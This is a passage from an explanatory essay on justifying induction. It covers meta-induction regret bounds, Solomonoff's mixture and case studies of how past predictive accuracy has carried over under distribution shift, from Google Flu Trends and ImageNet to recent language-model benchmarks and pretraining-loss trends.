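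She can protect herself by hedging. If she predicts 0.5 while the two methods are level, the adversary can only cost her half a point. With *m* methods, she predicts a weighted average of their predictions p₁ to pₘ:

prediction = (w₁p₁ + … + wₘpₘ) / (w₁ + … + wₘ)

Each method's weight grows exponentially with S, its total score over the *n* rounds so far:

w = e^(ηS), where η = √(8 ln m / (n + 1))

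The learning rate, η, determines how much a lead increases a method's weight. With ten methods, η is about 0.43 after 100 rounds, so a method ten points ahead of another has about 70 times its weight. After 10,000 rounds, η is about 0.043, and the same lead gives a method only 1.5 times the other's weight.

Spelda and Stritecky, in *Human Induction in Machine Learning*, give the resulting guarantee:

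regret ≤ 1.78 · √(ln m / n)

For ten methods, that is about 27 percentage points after 100 rounds and 2.7 after 10,000. With 100 methods, the figures rise only to 38 and 3.8. The bound holds for any sequence of events, even one chosen by an adversary who knows exactly how the learner computes her weights. To make the mixture lose heavily, the adversary has to make the methods with most of the weight lose heavily, which worsens their records too. Although the average shortfall shrinks, the bound allows the total to keep growing, from 27 rounds' worth of score after 100 rounds to 270 after 10,000.

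A picker who mixes the two methods leaves the first wood with colour ahead of gills by 90 correct answers to 80, so she gives colour about 91% of the weight. In the second wood the two methods are level after about 14 mushrooms, and after 30 she gives gills 91% of the weight.

### Schurz's two steps

Reichenbach claimed that induction about events would succeed if any method could, and the soothsayer was a counterexample. Schurz (2024), in *Meta-inductive Justification of Inductive Generalizations*, instead makes the claim about meta-induction, which weights methods by their past success and predicts with the mixture.

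His first step is the mathematics above. Whatever happens, meta-induction will in the long run do at least as well as the best method available to it, and the bound limits how far it can fall behind before then. If someone who really can predict the future joins the pool, the mixture soon gives her almost all the weight. Meta-induction also works on the doubling blocks of 1s and 0s, which have no limiting frequency for the straight rule to find. After 1,023 symbols, guessing that the next symbol will repeat the last has been right 1,013 times out of 1,022. Someone who mixes that method with guessing the more common symbol is at most 4.6 percentage points behind it, so she scores at least 94%.

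The second step is empirical. Methods that project observed patterns have so far predicted much better than horoscopes or crystal balls, so the mixture now gives them most of the weight. Schurz concludes that we are justified in continuing to favour ordinary induction. This is still an inference from past success, but he thinks it is no longer circular, because a theorem rather than past success justifies choosing methods by their records.

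Schurz calls this an optimality justification and distinguishes it from showing that a method is reliable. In a world where no method can predict better than chance, meta-induction is still optimal, but it is useless. He adds that someone can have good reason to follow a method without having good reason to believe its predictions. If the best available weather forecast is only slightly better than a guess, it makes sense to use it while suspending judgement about whether it will rain.

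Reichenbach could never answer the objection that too many rules share his long-run guarantee. Sterkenburg points out that meta-induction would have the same problem if its guarantee covered only the long run. The bound for finite numbers of rounds answers the objection because it excludes, for example, a strategy that makes nonsensical predictions for a million rounds, which will break the bound on some sequences. The bound restricts strategies less early on, because with ten methods it exceeds 100 points until the eighth round.

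Sterkenburg thinks the argument may bring us as close to a justification of induction as we can get, but he adds two qualifications. One is that we can give a method the most weight without following it. If science has ten times the weight of each of 30 rivals, it still has only a quarter of the total, and the rivals can outvote it. The second step therefore requires science to have been better by a wide margin. The other is that the argument justifies following science only *for now*, because it doesn't guarantee that science will still have the best record next year.

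Schurz accepts that new evidence could overturn the conclusion, but replies that the same is true of every scientific theory. He gives more attention to a related worry, that the mixture gives a prediction only for the next event, whereas people want to generalize about all events. His answer is to give the methods other tasks, such as predicting events far in the future. Scientists can test the methods without waiting for those events by having them "predict" past events that their designers did not use. Ice ages, for example, come about 100,000 years apart, but scientists can check predictions about them against past temperatures inferred from oxygen isotopes in Greenland ice.

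Schurz thinks we are justified in treating cases as exchangeable if, across many varied tests, the mixture's probabilities depend on how often an event has occurred but not on the order of the observations. The assumption that Suppes criticised would then be a conclusion from experience. The picker's cases would fail this test, because colour gave the right answer mostly in the early ones. Schurz concedes that even when cases pass, the claim that a law holds forever needs support from principles beyond predictive success.

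### Which methods are in the pool

The guarantee compares the mixture only with methods in the pool. Eckhart Arnold objected in 2010 that no strategy can in general be optimal for an infinite pool, and Schurz replied that people can only consider finitely many methods. Sterkenburg agrees that Arnold's objection doesn't apply to a finite pool, but he argues that people keep inventing methods, so the guarantee must also hold as the pool grows.

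Schurz has since extended the theorem to pools that grow, provided that the number of methods grows more slowly than exponentially. This condition matters because the bound depends on ln m / n. A pool of 100 million methods has a bound of only 7.6 points after 10,000 rounds. But if the number of methods doubled every round, ln m / n would stay at ln 2 and the bound would stay at 148 points, which is too high to rule anything out.

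A growing pool of methods also makes track records harder to interpret. Anyone can write a method today that "predicts" all of last year's events by listing them. Schurz excludes such methods by requiring that designers not use the events they are scored on, but this works only if somebody knows what the designers looked at.

### Wolpert's challenge

According to the no-free-lunch theorem, every method, including meta-induction, has the same average score over all possible sequences. Wolpert (2021), in *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction*, explains how this can be true alongside the guarantee about regret. His theorem averages each method's scores separately, whereas regret compares two methods on the same sequence.

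A learner who mixes "always 0" and "always 1" for 100 rounds scores about 99 if every event is the same. "Always 0" scores 100 if every event is a 0 and nothing if every event is a 1. Over all possible sequences, the learner and "always 0" both average exactly 50, because her deficits on some sequences cancel her leads on others. Her biggest lead over "always 0" is about 99 points, but she never trails it by more than about 15.

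Wolpert denies that this gives her a reason to prefer the mixture. On the usual Bayesian theory of decision, a person should choose the method with the highest expected score, regardless of how the two methods' scores are paired across sequences. He concludes that Schurz's reasoning is "subtle and rich but ultimately flawed". He also doubts that the guarantee has much to do with science, since scientists seldom consider more than a few theories at once and do not revise them after every observation.

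Schurz had addressed the conflict in 2017, in *No Free Lunch Theorem, Inductive Skepticism, and the Optimality of Meta-induction*. He points out that giving every infinite sequence equal weight assigns a probability of zero to all the worlds in which meta-induction clearly beats inferior methods. There are uncountably many such worlds, and they are the only ones in which intelligent prediction has any chance. Wolpert insists that his theorem doesn't depend on equal weights, because the result is the same if we average over all possible ways of assigning weights. Schurz replies that averaging equally over all weightings amounts to weighting the sequences equally.

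Wolpert is right that a bound on regret is no reason to *expect* good predictions. But his argument relies on expected scores, which someone can't calculate if she has no idea how likely each sequence is. The mixture appeals to her because it limits how much she can lose by not having picked the best method at the start. Neither theorem shows whether that limit is what she should care about, because that is a question about how to decide under ignorance.

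### From the mixture back to ordinary induction

Most critics have attacked the first step. Bakshi (2025), in *Identification and Indetermination in the Meta-Inductive Approach to Induction*, grants it and attacks the second. He says Schurz devotes less than two pages of a 372-page book to that second step.

Bakshi first objects that we can't check induction's record until we know which methods count as inductive. Schurz and Paul Thorn have proposed using Norton's material theory to identify them. On that theory, local facts make an induction good. But this theory can conflict with meta-induction. Marie Curie, for example, inferred that radium chloride would have the same crystalline form as barium chloride. For Norton this was a good inference because a principle of crystallography supported it, whether or not anyone had a record of success with such inferences, but a meta-inductivist would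 have needed that record.

This complaint seems less serious than the other. Sterkenburg had already suggested identifying induction with scientific method, which people can tell apart from astrology even if they can't define it. Someone who only wants to predict can follow the methods with the most weight, regardless of what philosophers call them.

He also objects that many methods have the same record as induction. For any future round, we can describe a method that agrees with induction until then and disagrees afterwards. Suppose the picker's pool contains "go by gills" and "go by gills in the woods I know and by the opposite in any other". When she reaches a new wood, both have the same score and so the same weight, and the mixture predicts 0.5 for every mushroom. She will not regret this for long, because one of the two will score worse once the expert starts giving answers, but she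 has no guidance on the first mushroom.

Bakshi concludes that meta-induction can't justify ordinary induction even for now. This conclusion is too strong for the methods he lists, which each depart from induction at a different round. Only one of them disagrees with induction about the next event, so if the pool contained induction and ten of them, ten of the 11 methods would make the same prediction. But this objection fails if the pool may also contain methods that switch back and forth, because as many of those methods predict a 1 next as predict a 0.

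Schurz wants to exclude such methods because they are more complex. Bakshi answers that excluding a method in advance assumes something about the world, namely that the method won't predict well. Schurz has also proved that a meta-inductivist who tracks only the basic methods can still do as well, in the long run, as any sequence of switches between them, as long as the switches are rare enough. This limits her regret if the world does switch, but she can't use it to predict whether it will. Bakshi therefore has a good case that Goodman's problem has survived, because choosing the pool of methods requires an inductive bias even though the theorem doesn't.

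### A mixture of all programs

Ray Solomonoff had proposed a way to avoid choosing a pool in 1964, which was to include every method that a computer can carry out. His mixture gives each program a weight of

w = 2^(−length in bits)

so every additional bit halves the weight. A program's weight is also the chance of producing it by tossing a coin for each bit.

Here it is convenient to score predictions by logarithmic loss. A forecaster who gave probability *p* to what actually happened loses log₂(1/p) bits: one bit if she had thought it as likely as not, two if she had given it one chance in four. Her losses over a whole sequence add up to log₂(1/P), where P is the probability she gave to the sequence. Let ν(x) be the probability that some program gave to the observed sequence x, and ξ(x) the probability that the mixture gave it. Since the mixture is a sum that includes w·ν(x), and none of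 the other terms is negative,

ξ(x) ≥ w · ν(x)

and taking logarithms gives

loss of mixture − loss of program ≤ log₂(1/w) = length of program

If a program of 100 bits predicts the data well, the mixture's total loss exceeds the program's by at most 100 bits, however long the sequence lasts. The proof works for any set of weights. With ten equally weighted methods, the total regret is at most about 3.3 bits. As Sterkenburg notes, logarithmic loss thus allows regret per round to fall as 1/n, much faster than the 1/√n of the earlier bound.

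Critics object that a program's length depends on the language it is written in. Solomonoff's defenders reply that an interpreter lets one language run programs written in another, so changing languages adds at most the interpreter's length to the regret. This fixed addition hardly matters for an endless sequence, but it can matter as much as we like for any finite one. Ebtekar and colleagues cite a result that a suitable choice of language can give Solomonoff's mixture any probability distribution over sequences of a given length. In some language, therefore, the mixture assigns a high probability to the next thousand emeralds being blue.

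The mixture also can't be computed. Some programs stop producing output but keep running forever, and no general procedure can identify them all, so no computer can add up the sum. No computable predictor can fully replace the mixture either. Given any such predictor, we can build a sequence by computing, at each step, which symbol it assigns the lower probability and writing that one. The predictor then loses at least one bit every round, but some other program predicts the sequence perfectly, because we produced it by a computation. We could add that program to the predictor's pool, but the same construction would then defeat the enlarged predictor.

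### What a rival would have to know

In September 2026, Ebtekar and colleagues proved a stronger theorem about a version of Solomonoff's mixture whose programs can consult everything its user already has, such as a snapshot of the internet. A program can then be short because it points to something long. For example, someone can specify *Hamlet* by writing out the whole play, but a command that downloads it is shorter, and the words "Text of Hamlet" are enough for a reader who knows where to find a copy. Similarly, a large predictive model that anyone can download counts as a short program.

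Let I be the number of bits by which the mixture's loss on the data would fall if it could also consult a rival's code. I measures how much the code reveals about these particular data, beyond what the mixture could already find out. The theorem states that, for every rival and every sequence of data,

loss of mixture − loss of rival ≤ I + c

where c is a constant that depends only on the basic computer.

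The proof compares the real mixture with one that has access to the rival's code. The second mixture could run that code, so it would do about as well as the rival. By definition, the real mixture's loss is greater than the second's by I, so it is at most the rival's loss plus I plus the constant.

Suppose a rival program contains a list of the next 1,000 tosses of a fair coin. It predicts them perfectly, whereas the mixture loses about 1,000 bits, and I is also about 1,000. Nobody could write such a program before the tosses except by luck. Suppose instead that the rival's code consists of a simple rule and an endless list of random digits unrelated to the data. Its code is infinitely long, so the older bound based on length sets no limit on how much it can beat the mixture by. In the new theorem, I is close to zero, so the rival can't beat the mixture by much. The three researchers also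 prove that no short program can create information about the data from nothing, even with a source of random numbers.

They present this as a better answer to the problem of language. If we already have a more suitable language, the background information contains it, and a short program can retrieve it. The constant c still depends on the basic computer, but they say we can choose one that keeps c small. The theorem is therefore relative to a starting point, as they acknowledge, but that starting point describes what a learner has available rather than an absolute standard of simplicity.

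The theorem does not guarantee accurate predictions, as the paper acknowledges. If every future event were the toss of a fair coin, the mixture would incur a loss of one bit on each toss but have almost no regret, because every other method would do as badly. Likewise, if mushrooms in the next wood followed rules unrelated to anything on record, the mixture would fail there, and so would every other method people could have used.

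Nobody will ever use the ideal mixture, so its practical interest depends on whether real systems resemble it. Ebtekar and colleagues call the evidence for this resemblance preliminary. They cite an experiment in which Jordi Grau-Moya and colleagues trained a neural network to imitate Solomonoff's mixture, using the output of random programs. The network also did well on new inputs. Training on those outputs doesn't determine how a network will behave on other inputs, so Ebtekar and colleagues infer that this network must have had a helpful bias of its own.

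### When the answers stop coming

Spelda and Stritecky apply Schurz's argument to deployed machine learning models. They distinguish two inductions. The model projects patterns from its training data to new cases, and developers measure how well it does this on a test set. The people who deploy it then infer that the conditions of use will resemble the test conditions, and the test score carries over only if they are right. Learning theory can't justify this second induction without circular reasoning, because it has to assume that cases are i.i.d. or at least exchangeable.

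They propose to replace this assumption with a record of how well each training method's models have performed in successive deployment environments. Developers would score the methods on that record and weight them by their scores. The guarantee would hold even if the environments shifted arbitrarily or an opponent chose them, as spammers do when they change their messages to get past a filter.

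But such a record accumulates slowly, because each round is now a whole environment rather than a single case. Suppose a company has ten ways of training a diagnostic model and deploys the results in one hospital after another. After 20 hospitals, the bound on regret is 60 points, however many patients each one treats. Reducing it to five points would take about 2,900 hospitals. A company will often learn which method is best much sooner, but the guarantee has to hold even in the worst case.

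The record also requires someone to find out the right answers. Spelda and Stritecky are especially interested in what they call "elsewheres", such as distant astronomical objects or ancient climates, which models reconstruct from sparse and noisy data and which nobody can visit to check. Developers can score a method on similar problems whose answers can be checked, but then they have to assume that its success carries over to the elsewheres, which is the kind of assumption the record was meant to replace.

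If the expert stays behind in the first wood, the mushroom picker's weights stop changing. She keeps giving colour 91% of the weight, and her average score in the second wood is about 16%, even though she follows the optimal strategy exactly. The guarantee doesn't apply to these rounds because nobody scores them.

Even with the expert beside her, the guarantee compares her with the best *single* method over her whole record. Suppose she examines 100 mushrooms in each wood. Colour is right for 100 of the 200 and gills for 160, but switching from colour to gills on entering the second wood would have been right for 170. The ordinary bound guarantees her a score within about ten percentage points of the gills' 80%, but guarantees nothing directly about the 85% from switching. Other versions of the algorithm compete with such switches, but with larger regret. If neither feature predicts anything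 in the second wood, no version helps, and she needs a new method in her pool.

She also has to be able to survive her mistakes, because the bound counts an error as a loss of at most one point, which later successes can outweigh. It also requires that hedging be possible, meaning that a prediction halfway between two others loses no more than they lose on average. This holds for stated probabilities but not for eating half a mushroom, since half a death cap may be enough to kill her. If she has to decide only once, with no record, then *n* is 1, and even with only two methods to choose from the bound is 148 points, which is above the scale's maximum of 100.

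## 2008 to 2026: how well past accuracy has predicted later accuracy

The bounds in the last two sections describe the worst case. To learn what usually happens, people have to score a predictor with a good record again on new cases. Google Flu Trends became the best-known example, partly because a public agency kept publishing the figures that the system was supposed to predict.

### Google Flu Trends

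In 2008 Google began using search queries to estimate how many Americans were visiting a doctor with a flu-like illness. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) already published this figure, but usually about two weeks late. Google's engineers compared 50 million search terms with 1,152 data points from the CDC and kept about 45 terms that matched well.

With so many candidates, some terms will match by luck. Even if each term had been a simple right-or-wrong rule and the data points had been independent, the error bound for picking the best of many rules would have left a margin of more than nine percentage points. Flu figures for neighbouring weeks are far from independent, so the real margin was wider. Other terms, such as searches about high school basketball, rose and fell with flu only because both are common in winter. The engineers removed the seasonal terms they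 noticed, but the system had still partly learned to detect winter. This shortcut failed in 2009, when a new strain of flu spread outside the usual season and the system missed it completely.

Google revised the system that year. From August 2011 to September 2013, the revised version's estimates were too high in 100 of 108 weeks. They were more than 50% too high in the winter of 2011–12, and in February 2013 *Nature* reported that they were more than double the CDC's figure. In 2014, four outside researchers compared Google's estimates with a simple method that projected the CDC's delayed figures forward and adjusted for the season. That method had 36% less error on average than Google's estimates. Combining the two gave 52% less error than Google's estimates alone, so the searches did contain useful information. Each week's error in Google's estimates also predicted the next week's, and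 regular comparison with the CDC's reports would have removed much of the error.

Many people blamed the overestimates on news coverage of a bad flu season, which might have led healthy people to search for symptoms. The four researchers doubted that this could explain more than two years of errors, since earlier scares hadn't caused such a problem. They suspected Google's changes to its search engine. Google reported in June 2011 that it was suggesting additional search terms to users, and in February 2012 that it was showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as "fever" or "cough". Searches for flu treatments, and for ways to tell flu from a cold, closely tracked the errors. The researchers couldn't prove the connection because Google had never published the 45 search terms the system used.

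The two faults they found are of different kinds. Choosing among 50 million search terms invites overfitting, and testing on fresh data from the same years would have exposed it. If the search engine then changed so that the same number of searches came from fewer ill people, that was a concept shift, which no test Google could have run in 2009 would have revealed.

### When the forecast changes the outcome

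Google changed its search page for commercial reasons, which accidentally made its flu estimates less accurate. In other cases, people change their behaviour because of the forecast itself, or because of a policy that relies on it. The economist Robert Lucas made this a central problem in economics in 1976. Past data might show that unemployment is low when inflation is high, so a government might try to reduce unemployment by raising inflation. But if the pattern held only because firms and workers had not expected the inflation, it will weaken once they expect it and allow for it in wages and prices. A model fitted under one policy describes how people behave under that policy, so even if it has been accurate, it may fail when the policy changes.

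In 2020 Juan Perdomo and colleagues gave the problem a general form, performative prediction, in which the data a model is used on depend on the model itself. Suppose that 20% of a town would catch flu if nobody issued a forecast, and that each percentage point in the forecast scares enough people into getting vaccinated to lower the rate by half a point. A forecast of 20% would then lead to an actual rate of 10%. If each year's rate became the next year's forecast, the following rates would be 15%, 12.5% and 13.75%, gradually approaching 13⅓%, the only forecast that would still be correct after people reacted to it. Perdomo and colleagues called such a model stable, and proved that repeated retraining converges to one if the data respond weakly enough to the model. If each point in the forecast lowered the rate by a point and a half, the stable forecast would be 8%, but retraining would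 produce forecasts that swing further and further from it.

The first forecast in this example looks wrong by ten points, although it would have been right if the town had ignored it. A forecaster's record once her forecasts are in use can therefore overstate or understate how much she knew.

*Induced Domain Adaptation* (Liu, Chen and Wei, 2021) describes a second example, a lender's model that gives debt a weight of −10 and savings a weight of +5. Suppose an applicant with debts of $40,000 and savings of $20,000 uses all the savings to pay down the debt. The savings part of the score falls by 100,000 and the debt part rises by 200,000, so the applicant looks much better but still owes $20,000 more than he or she owns. Whether the lender is misled depends on why debt predicted default in the old records. If debt itself makes people default, for instance through the interest, the applicant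 really is a safer borrower, and the change is only a covariate shift. If debt was a sign of something else, such as careless spending, the change is a concept shift.

Liu and colleagues prove that the three-term bound of Ben-David and colleagues still holds in this setting, but the distance and the best joint error now depend on the chosen rule. That makes the bound harder to use, because the inputs needed to estimate the distance don't exist until the lender has deployed the rule. They also prove a lower limit on error. If the share of applicants who repay falls from 80% to 60% after deployment and the model still approves 80%, it must be wrong for at least 10% of applicants either before or after the change.

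A Ponzi scheme is a more extreme case, because the process that builds its record also guarantees its collapse. The organiser pays earlier investors with the deposits of later ones. Suppose each investor puts in $100 and receives $150 a month later, and the scheme has no other income. Paying 100 investors takes $15,000, so 150 people have to join that month, then 225 the month after. By the twentieth month the scheme needs about 330,000 new investors, and by the fortieth more than a billion. Until recruitment fails, every investor whose month is up has actually been paid a 50% profit, so by the straight rule the chance of the next payment is 100%. When recruitment fails, the latest group loses everything, and because each group is 1.5 times the size of the one before, that group is about a third of everyone who ever joined.

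Bernard Madoff ran a subtler version for more than a decade, through rising and falling markets, so his clients could have said that his record had already survived several shifts. The scheme collapsed in 2008, when the financial crisis led too many of them to ask for their money at once. Investigating where the returns came from would have helped a cautious client, but waiting for more years of returns would not, since each year would have looked like the others. This is close to Norton's view that a good induction depends on facts about its own subject. Even the lessons of old frauds go out of date, because the next fraudster knows which warning signs people have learned to look for.

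### A second test set for ImageNet

Nobody reacts to a photograph classifier in this way, and its makers can test it on as many pictures as they like. From about 2010, researchers measured progress in computer vision on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. They trained models on one part and always reported accuracy on the same 50,000 other pictures. After almost a decade, many worried that they had been choosing models that happened to suit those 50,000.

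In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Benjamin Recht and three colleagues checked how well past accuracy predicted accuracy on new pictures by building a new test set in the same way as the old one. They took candidate pictures from Flickr, the photo-sharing site that had supplied many of the originals, and paid online workers to select, from groups of pictures, those that showed a given category. They then chose ten pictures for each category so that workers' selection rates for the new pictures matched those for the old ones.

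Most models lost 11 to 14 percentage points of accuracy on the new test. AlexNet, the network that made deep learning famous in 2012, went from 56.5% to 44.0%, and the best model in the study went from 82.9% to 72.2%. The researchers calculated that the loss was equal to about five years of progress. Yet the order of the models hardly changed, and each point gained on the old test corresponded to a gain of about 1.1 points on the new one. If people had been tuning their models to the old pictures, the later and more heavily tuned models should have gained less on the new pictures than on the old ones.

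In 2020, Logan Engstrom and colleagues explained much of why accuracy fell even though the new pictures were collected by the same method. About ten workers looked at each picture, so the share who selected it was a noisy measure of how clearly it showed its category. The new candidates were poorer on average than the old pictures, so more of the new pictures that eight workers in ten selected had reached that share by luck and would have done worse with another ten workers. Matching the noisy shares therefore let in pictures that were harder than the originals. After correcting for this, Engstrom and colleagues put the unexplained part of an 11.7-point fall at about 3.6 points. Recht's group had itself found that accuracy was slightly higher than on the original test when the new version contained only the pictures workers selected most often. The group had tried to reproduce the original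 distribution as closely as it could, yet a detail of how it counted votes shifted the distribution enough to lower a model's accuracy by several points.

A ranking might survive such a shift if the better model gets right every picture that the worse one does, and some others too. It then can't fall behind, however the mix of pictures changes, so long as the correct answers stay the same. Horia Mania and Suvrit Sra found in 2020 that image models come fairly close to this condition. They mostly fail on the same pictures, and a worse model seldom succeeds where a better one fails.

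The mushroom picker's two rules are nothing like this. In the first wood, the colour rule is wrong for ten mushrooms in 100, and the gill rule is right for eight of those ten. If mushrooms like those eight become common, the gill rule can become the more accurate of the two, as it is in the second wood.

### Accuracy on the line

In 2021 John Miller and colleagues tested how general the ImageNet result was, in *Accuracy on the Line*. They trained and collected a large number of models and tested each one twice, on cases from its training distribution and on cases from another. The shifts included satellite photographs from later years and animals caught by automatic cameras in new places. For most shifts, when they plotted one accuracy against the other, the models fell close to a line:

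Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) ≈ a + b · Φ⁻¹(old accuracy)

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the bell curve's cumulative distribution. It stretches the ends of the scale, so going from 98% to 99% counts about as much as going from 50% to 60%. The line fit different kinds of model, amounts of training data and lengths of training.

A line of this sort is more useful than a single drop in accuracy, because someone who knows a and b for a hospital can predict a new model's accuracy there from its accuracy on its original data. Finding a and b still requires correct answers from the hospital. Christina Baek and colleagues found a partial solution in 2022. Where accuracies lie on a line, the rates at which pairs of models agree with each other lie on nearly the same line, and measuring agreement doesn't require any answers.

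Miller's group reported exceptions from the start. The relation was weak for some artificial distortions of pictures, and for a set of tissue slides in which models learn to spot tumours on slides from some hospitals and are tested on slides from another. Damien Teney and colleagues later showed, on real data sets, that the relation can be negative, so that choosing the model with the best score on data like its training data means choosing a worse one for shifted data. They thought that earlier studies had missed this because ordinary training produces models that are too alike. The negative relation appeared when they trained models to rely on different features. Amartya Sanyal and colleagues found in 2024 that wrong labels in the training data, together with features irrelevant to the answer, can be enough to make the relation negative.

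Olawale Salaudeen and colleagues made a sharper criticism in 2025. They worked out when a shift would reveal whether a model relies on shortcuts, and showed that under those conditions accuracy on the old data and accuracy on the new data should not have a strong positive correlation. Most of the standard benchmarks for this purpose do show one, so they may be poor tests for shortcuts. The many close linear relationships reported in the literature could also partly reflect which shifts researchers chose to collect.

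Expecting the ranking to hold on the next shift because it held on thirty past ones is another induction, from shifts that people have examined to one that they haven't. The thirty cases are good evidence for a company that expects new photographs of the same sort of thing, but poor evidence for one whose users may try to deceive the model, since few of those shifts involved an opponent.

### More data and more kinds of data

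A longer record from one place adds less than it seems to. Zhang and Rothenhäusler (2026), in *Summary-powered prediction under distribution shift*, looked at five years of daily sales of 50 items in ten shops. If the shops had all shared one distribution, differences between their records would have come only from chance in sampling. The actual differences were larger, but they still followed something like a bell curve. The two statisticians model this as a random shift, in which each part of the distribution becomes somewhat more or less common for no systematic reason. An average over n cases from one shop, used as an estimate for another, then has a variance of roughly

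(1/n + δ²) × the variance of a single case

where δ² measures the strength of the shift. More data reduces 1/n but leaves δ² as it was. If δ² is one thousandth, then 1,000 cases from the first shop are worth 500 from the second, and a million are worth only 999. Under the i.i.d. assumption, a million cases would be worth a million. A few totals from the second shop, such as the share of sales made at weekends, can be more valuable than another year of records from the first, and Zhang and Rothenhäusler generally improved their predictions by using such totals. The model doesn't cover a shift that has a direction, such as one that an opponent has chosen.

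The other remedy is to train on more kinds of data. In 2021 OpenAI released CLIP, a model trained on 400 million pictures and their captions from the internet. CLIP and a conventional network both scored 76.2% on ImageNet, though CLIP hadn't used ImageNet's training pictures. On sketches of the same categories, CLIP scored 60.2% and the conventional network 25.2%. On photographs of household objects from odd angles and in unusual rooms, CLIP scored 72.3% and the conventional network 32.6%. CLIP was far more accurate on these pictures than the linear trend among earlier models would have predicted from its ImageNet score.

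Either CLIP had learned to recognise things in styles it had never seen, or its 400 million training pictures included plenty of sketches. Prasanna Mayilvahanan and colleagues tested this in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2025). They filtered a similar collection of internet pictures to leave only natural photographs, then trained CLIP-style models on them. These models lost much of CLIP's advantage on drawings and other renditions. The researchers concluded that training on the whole web "merely creates the illusion" of generalizing to new domains.

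"Illusion" seems too strong for someone who only wants a classifier that can handle sketches, since CLIP does handle them. Broad training brings many situations inside the training distribution, so users in those situations no longer face a shift. The problem remains for users whose data falls outside even this broader distribution.

### One try and sixteen

By late 2026, leading models had learned from so much data that easy questions they usually got wrong were difficult to find. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tests how often such models get easy questions right every time. One question asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The exam has 544 questions in 136 families of four. The questions in a family require the same skill and are equally difficult, but differ in names, order or layout.

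Each of 18 models answered every question six times. The five best were right on 96% to 98% of single tries. For the strict score, a model passed a family only if it was right on four tries at each of the four questions, 16 in all. The same five models passed between 80.5% and 92.4% of families, with an average of 86%.

Some of that fall is expected from arithmetic, since a model with an independent 97% chance of being right on each try would get all 16 right only 61% of the time. Real models did better because their mistakes clustered on particular questions. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was right on 97.8% of single tries, and counting the best of four tries raised that only to 97.9%, so nearly all its errors came from questions it failed repeatedly. Across all the models, about half the shortfall came from questions a model always failed, and the rest from questions it sometimes got right. Small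 differences between models also grew, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 trailing Astra by 6.6 points on single tries and by 29.4 points on whole families.

Failing one question in a family was only a weak sign that a model would fail the others. Among the 12 best models, most families with any mistakes had them on just one of the four questions. A person testing such a model would often have seen three correct answers and then a wrong one. Different models tended to fail the same question, which suggests the failures were not random. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version but rarely failed the other three.

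About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading a picture, such as by miscounting objects or misjudging a direction. More reasoning did little to prevent these errors. When Google's Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned less, its strict score fell by 42 points on mathematical and symbolic tasks but by only three on visual ones. In another 8%, a model applied a regularity from its training data to a case where it no longer held. It answered a familiar version of the question and missed the detail that Kelly and colleagues had changed, as when someone alters the key condition of a well-known riddle.

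The exam includes only questions that some earlier model had got wrong, so scores such as the 86% understate accuracy on easy questions in general. Four people tried the first question in each family, and their answers were right 90.8% of the time, but nobody asked them to answer 16 times, so the comparison doesn't show that people are more reliable. Still, a business that plans to run the same task thousands of times a day needs the strict figure, and can't work it out from the accuracy on one try.

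A high score can also mislead when the marking is less strict than the people who will use the result. In SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which AI agents repair faults in real software, automatic tests decide whether each repair works. A study in METR's *Notes* (2026), a series of short research updates from an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that the software's maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the passing repairs it examined.

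### A trend that broke upward

In the records so far, past accuracy overstated later accuracy, but people who extrapolate a trend can also expect too little. Language models are first pretrained to predict the next piece of a text. Their pretraining loss is the same logarithmic loss used earlier to score Solomonoff's mixture, averaged over text they have not seen, and lower is better. On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record of this loss since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). The loss was measured on the same text throughout, taken from OpenAI's own code.

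Two days later, in the METR post *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the record, leaving out an internal OpenAI model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Someone projecting the first line from February to late November would have expected a fall of less than 0.02, but the second line gives about 0.12.

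Standard scaling laws would have suggested a slowdown. These are formulas, fitted to earlier models, that relate loss to the computing power C used in training:

loss = E + A / C^α

E is the part of the loss that more computing cannot remove. If C grows by the same factor every year, the rest of the loss shrinks by the same percentage every year, so the annual fall gets smaller. For example, if the rest is 0.40 and shrinks by 5% a year, it falls by 0.020 in the first year, 0.019 in the second and 0.018 in the third. The law applies to fixed methods, and better methods can lower the curve.

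How surprising the break was depends on how one interprets the years before it. Aubard (2026), in *OpenAI dévoile ses chiffres internes*, puts the loss at about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. That difference equals more than three years of progress at 0.022 a year, though the two models came out within months of each other. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss then changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. The slow trend line therefore covers one large drop followed by a long plateau.

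gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, explains the plateau and the break together. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. When it solved the problem, two years of ordinary research and a stock of unused computing power took effect at once. On this account the fast line is a company catching up, and it should flatten again when the backlog is gone. The few months of data since February fit that explanation and a lasting acceleration about equally well.

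Mowshowitz also reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement, and notes that OpenAI admits the test text is small. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how its models divide text into pieces, which can alter the loss per piece. This could make the plateau look flatter than it was, but the change came long before 2026, so it can't explain why the loss fell so fast after the plateau.

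By early December METR had widened its estimate to between four and ten times, depending on how one fits the trend, according to *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), from the Swedish news site Techkoll. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly. But two indexes that combine many tests of what finished models can do, one from METR and one from the research group Epoch AI, show no matching break in trend.

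The two kinds of measure can diverge because pretraining is only the first stage of training. In the second, reinforcement learning, models practise tasks and learn from the results. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) explains that pretraining loss does not depend on this second stage. Techkoll also reports Kaplan's observation that large-scale reinforcement learning greatly improved Anthropic's models while leaving their loss almost unchanged. METR researchers have suggested that models differ in how well they use a long answer to work through a problem, a skill that raises scores on the indexes but is not reflected in the loss.

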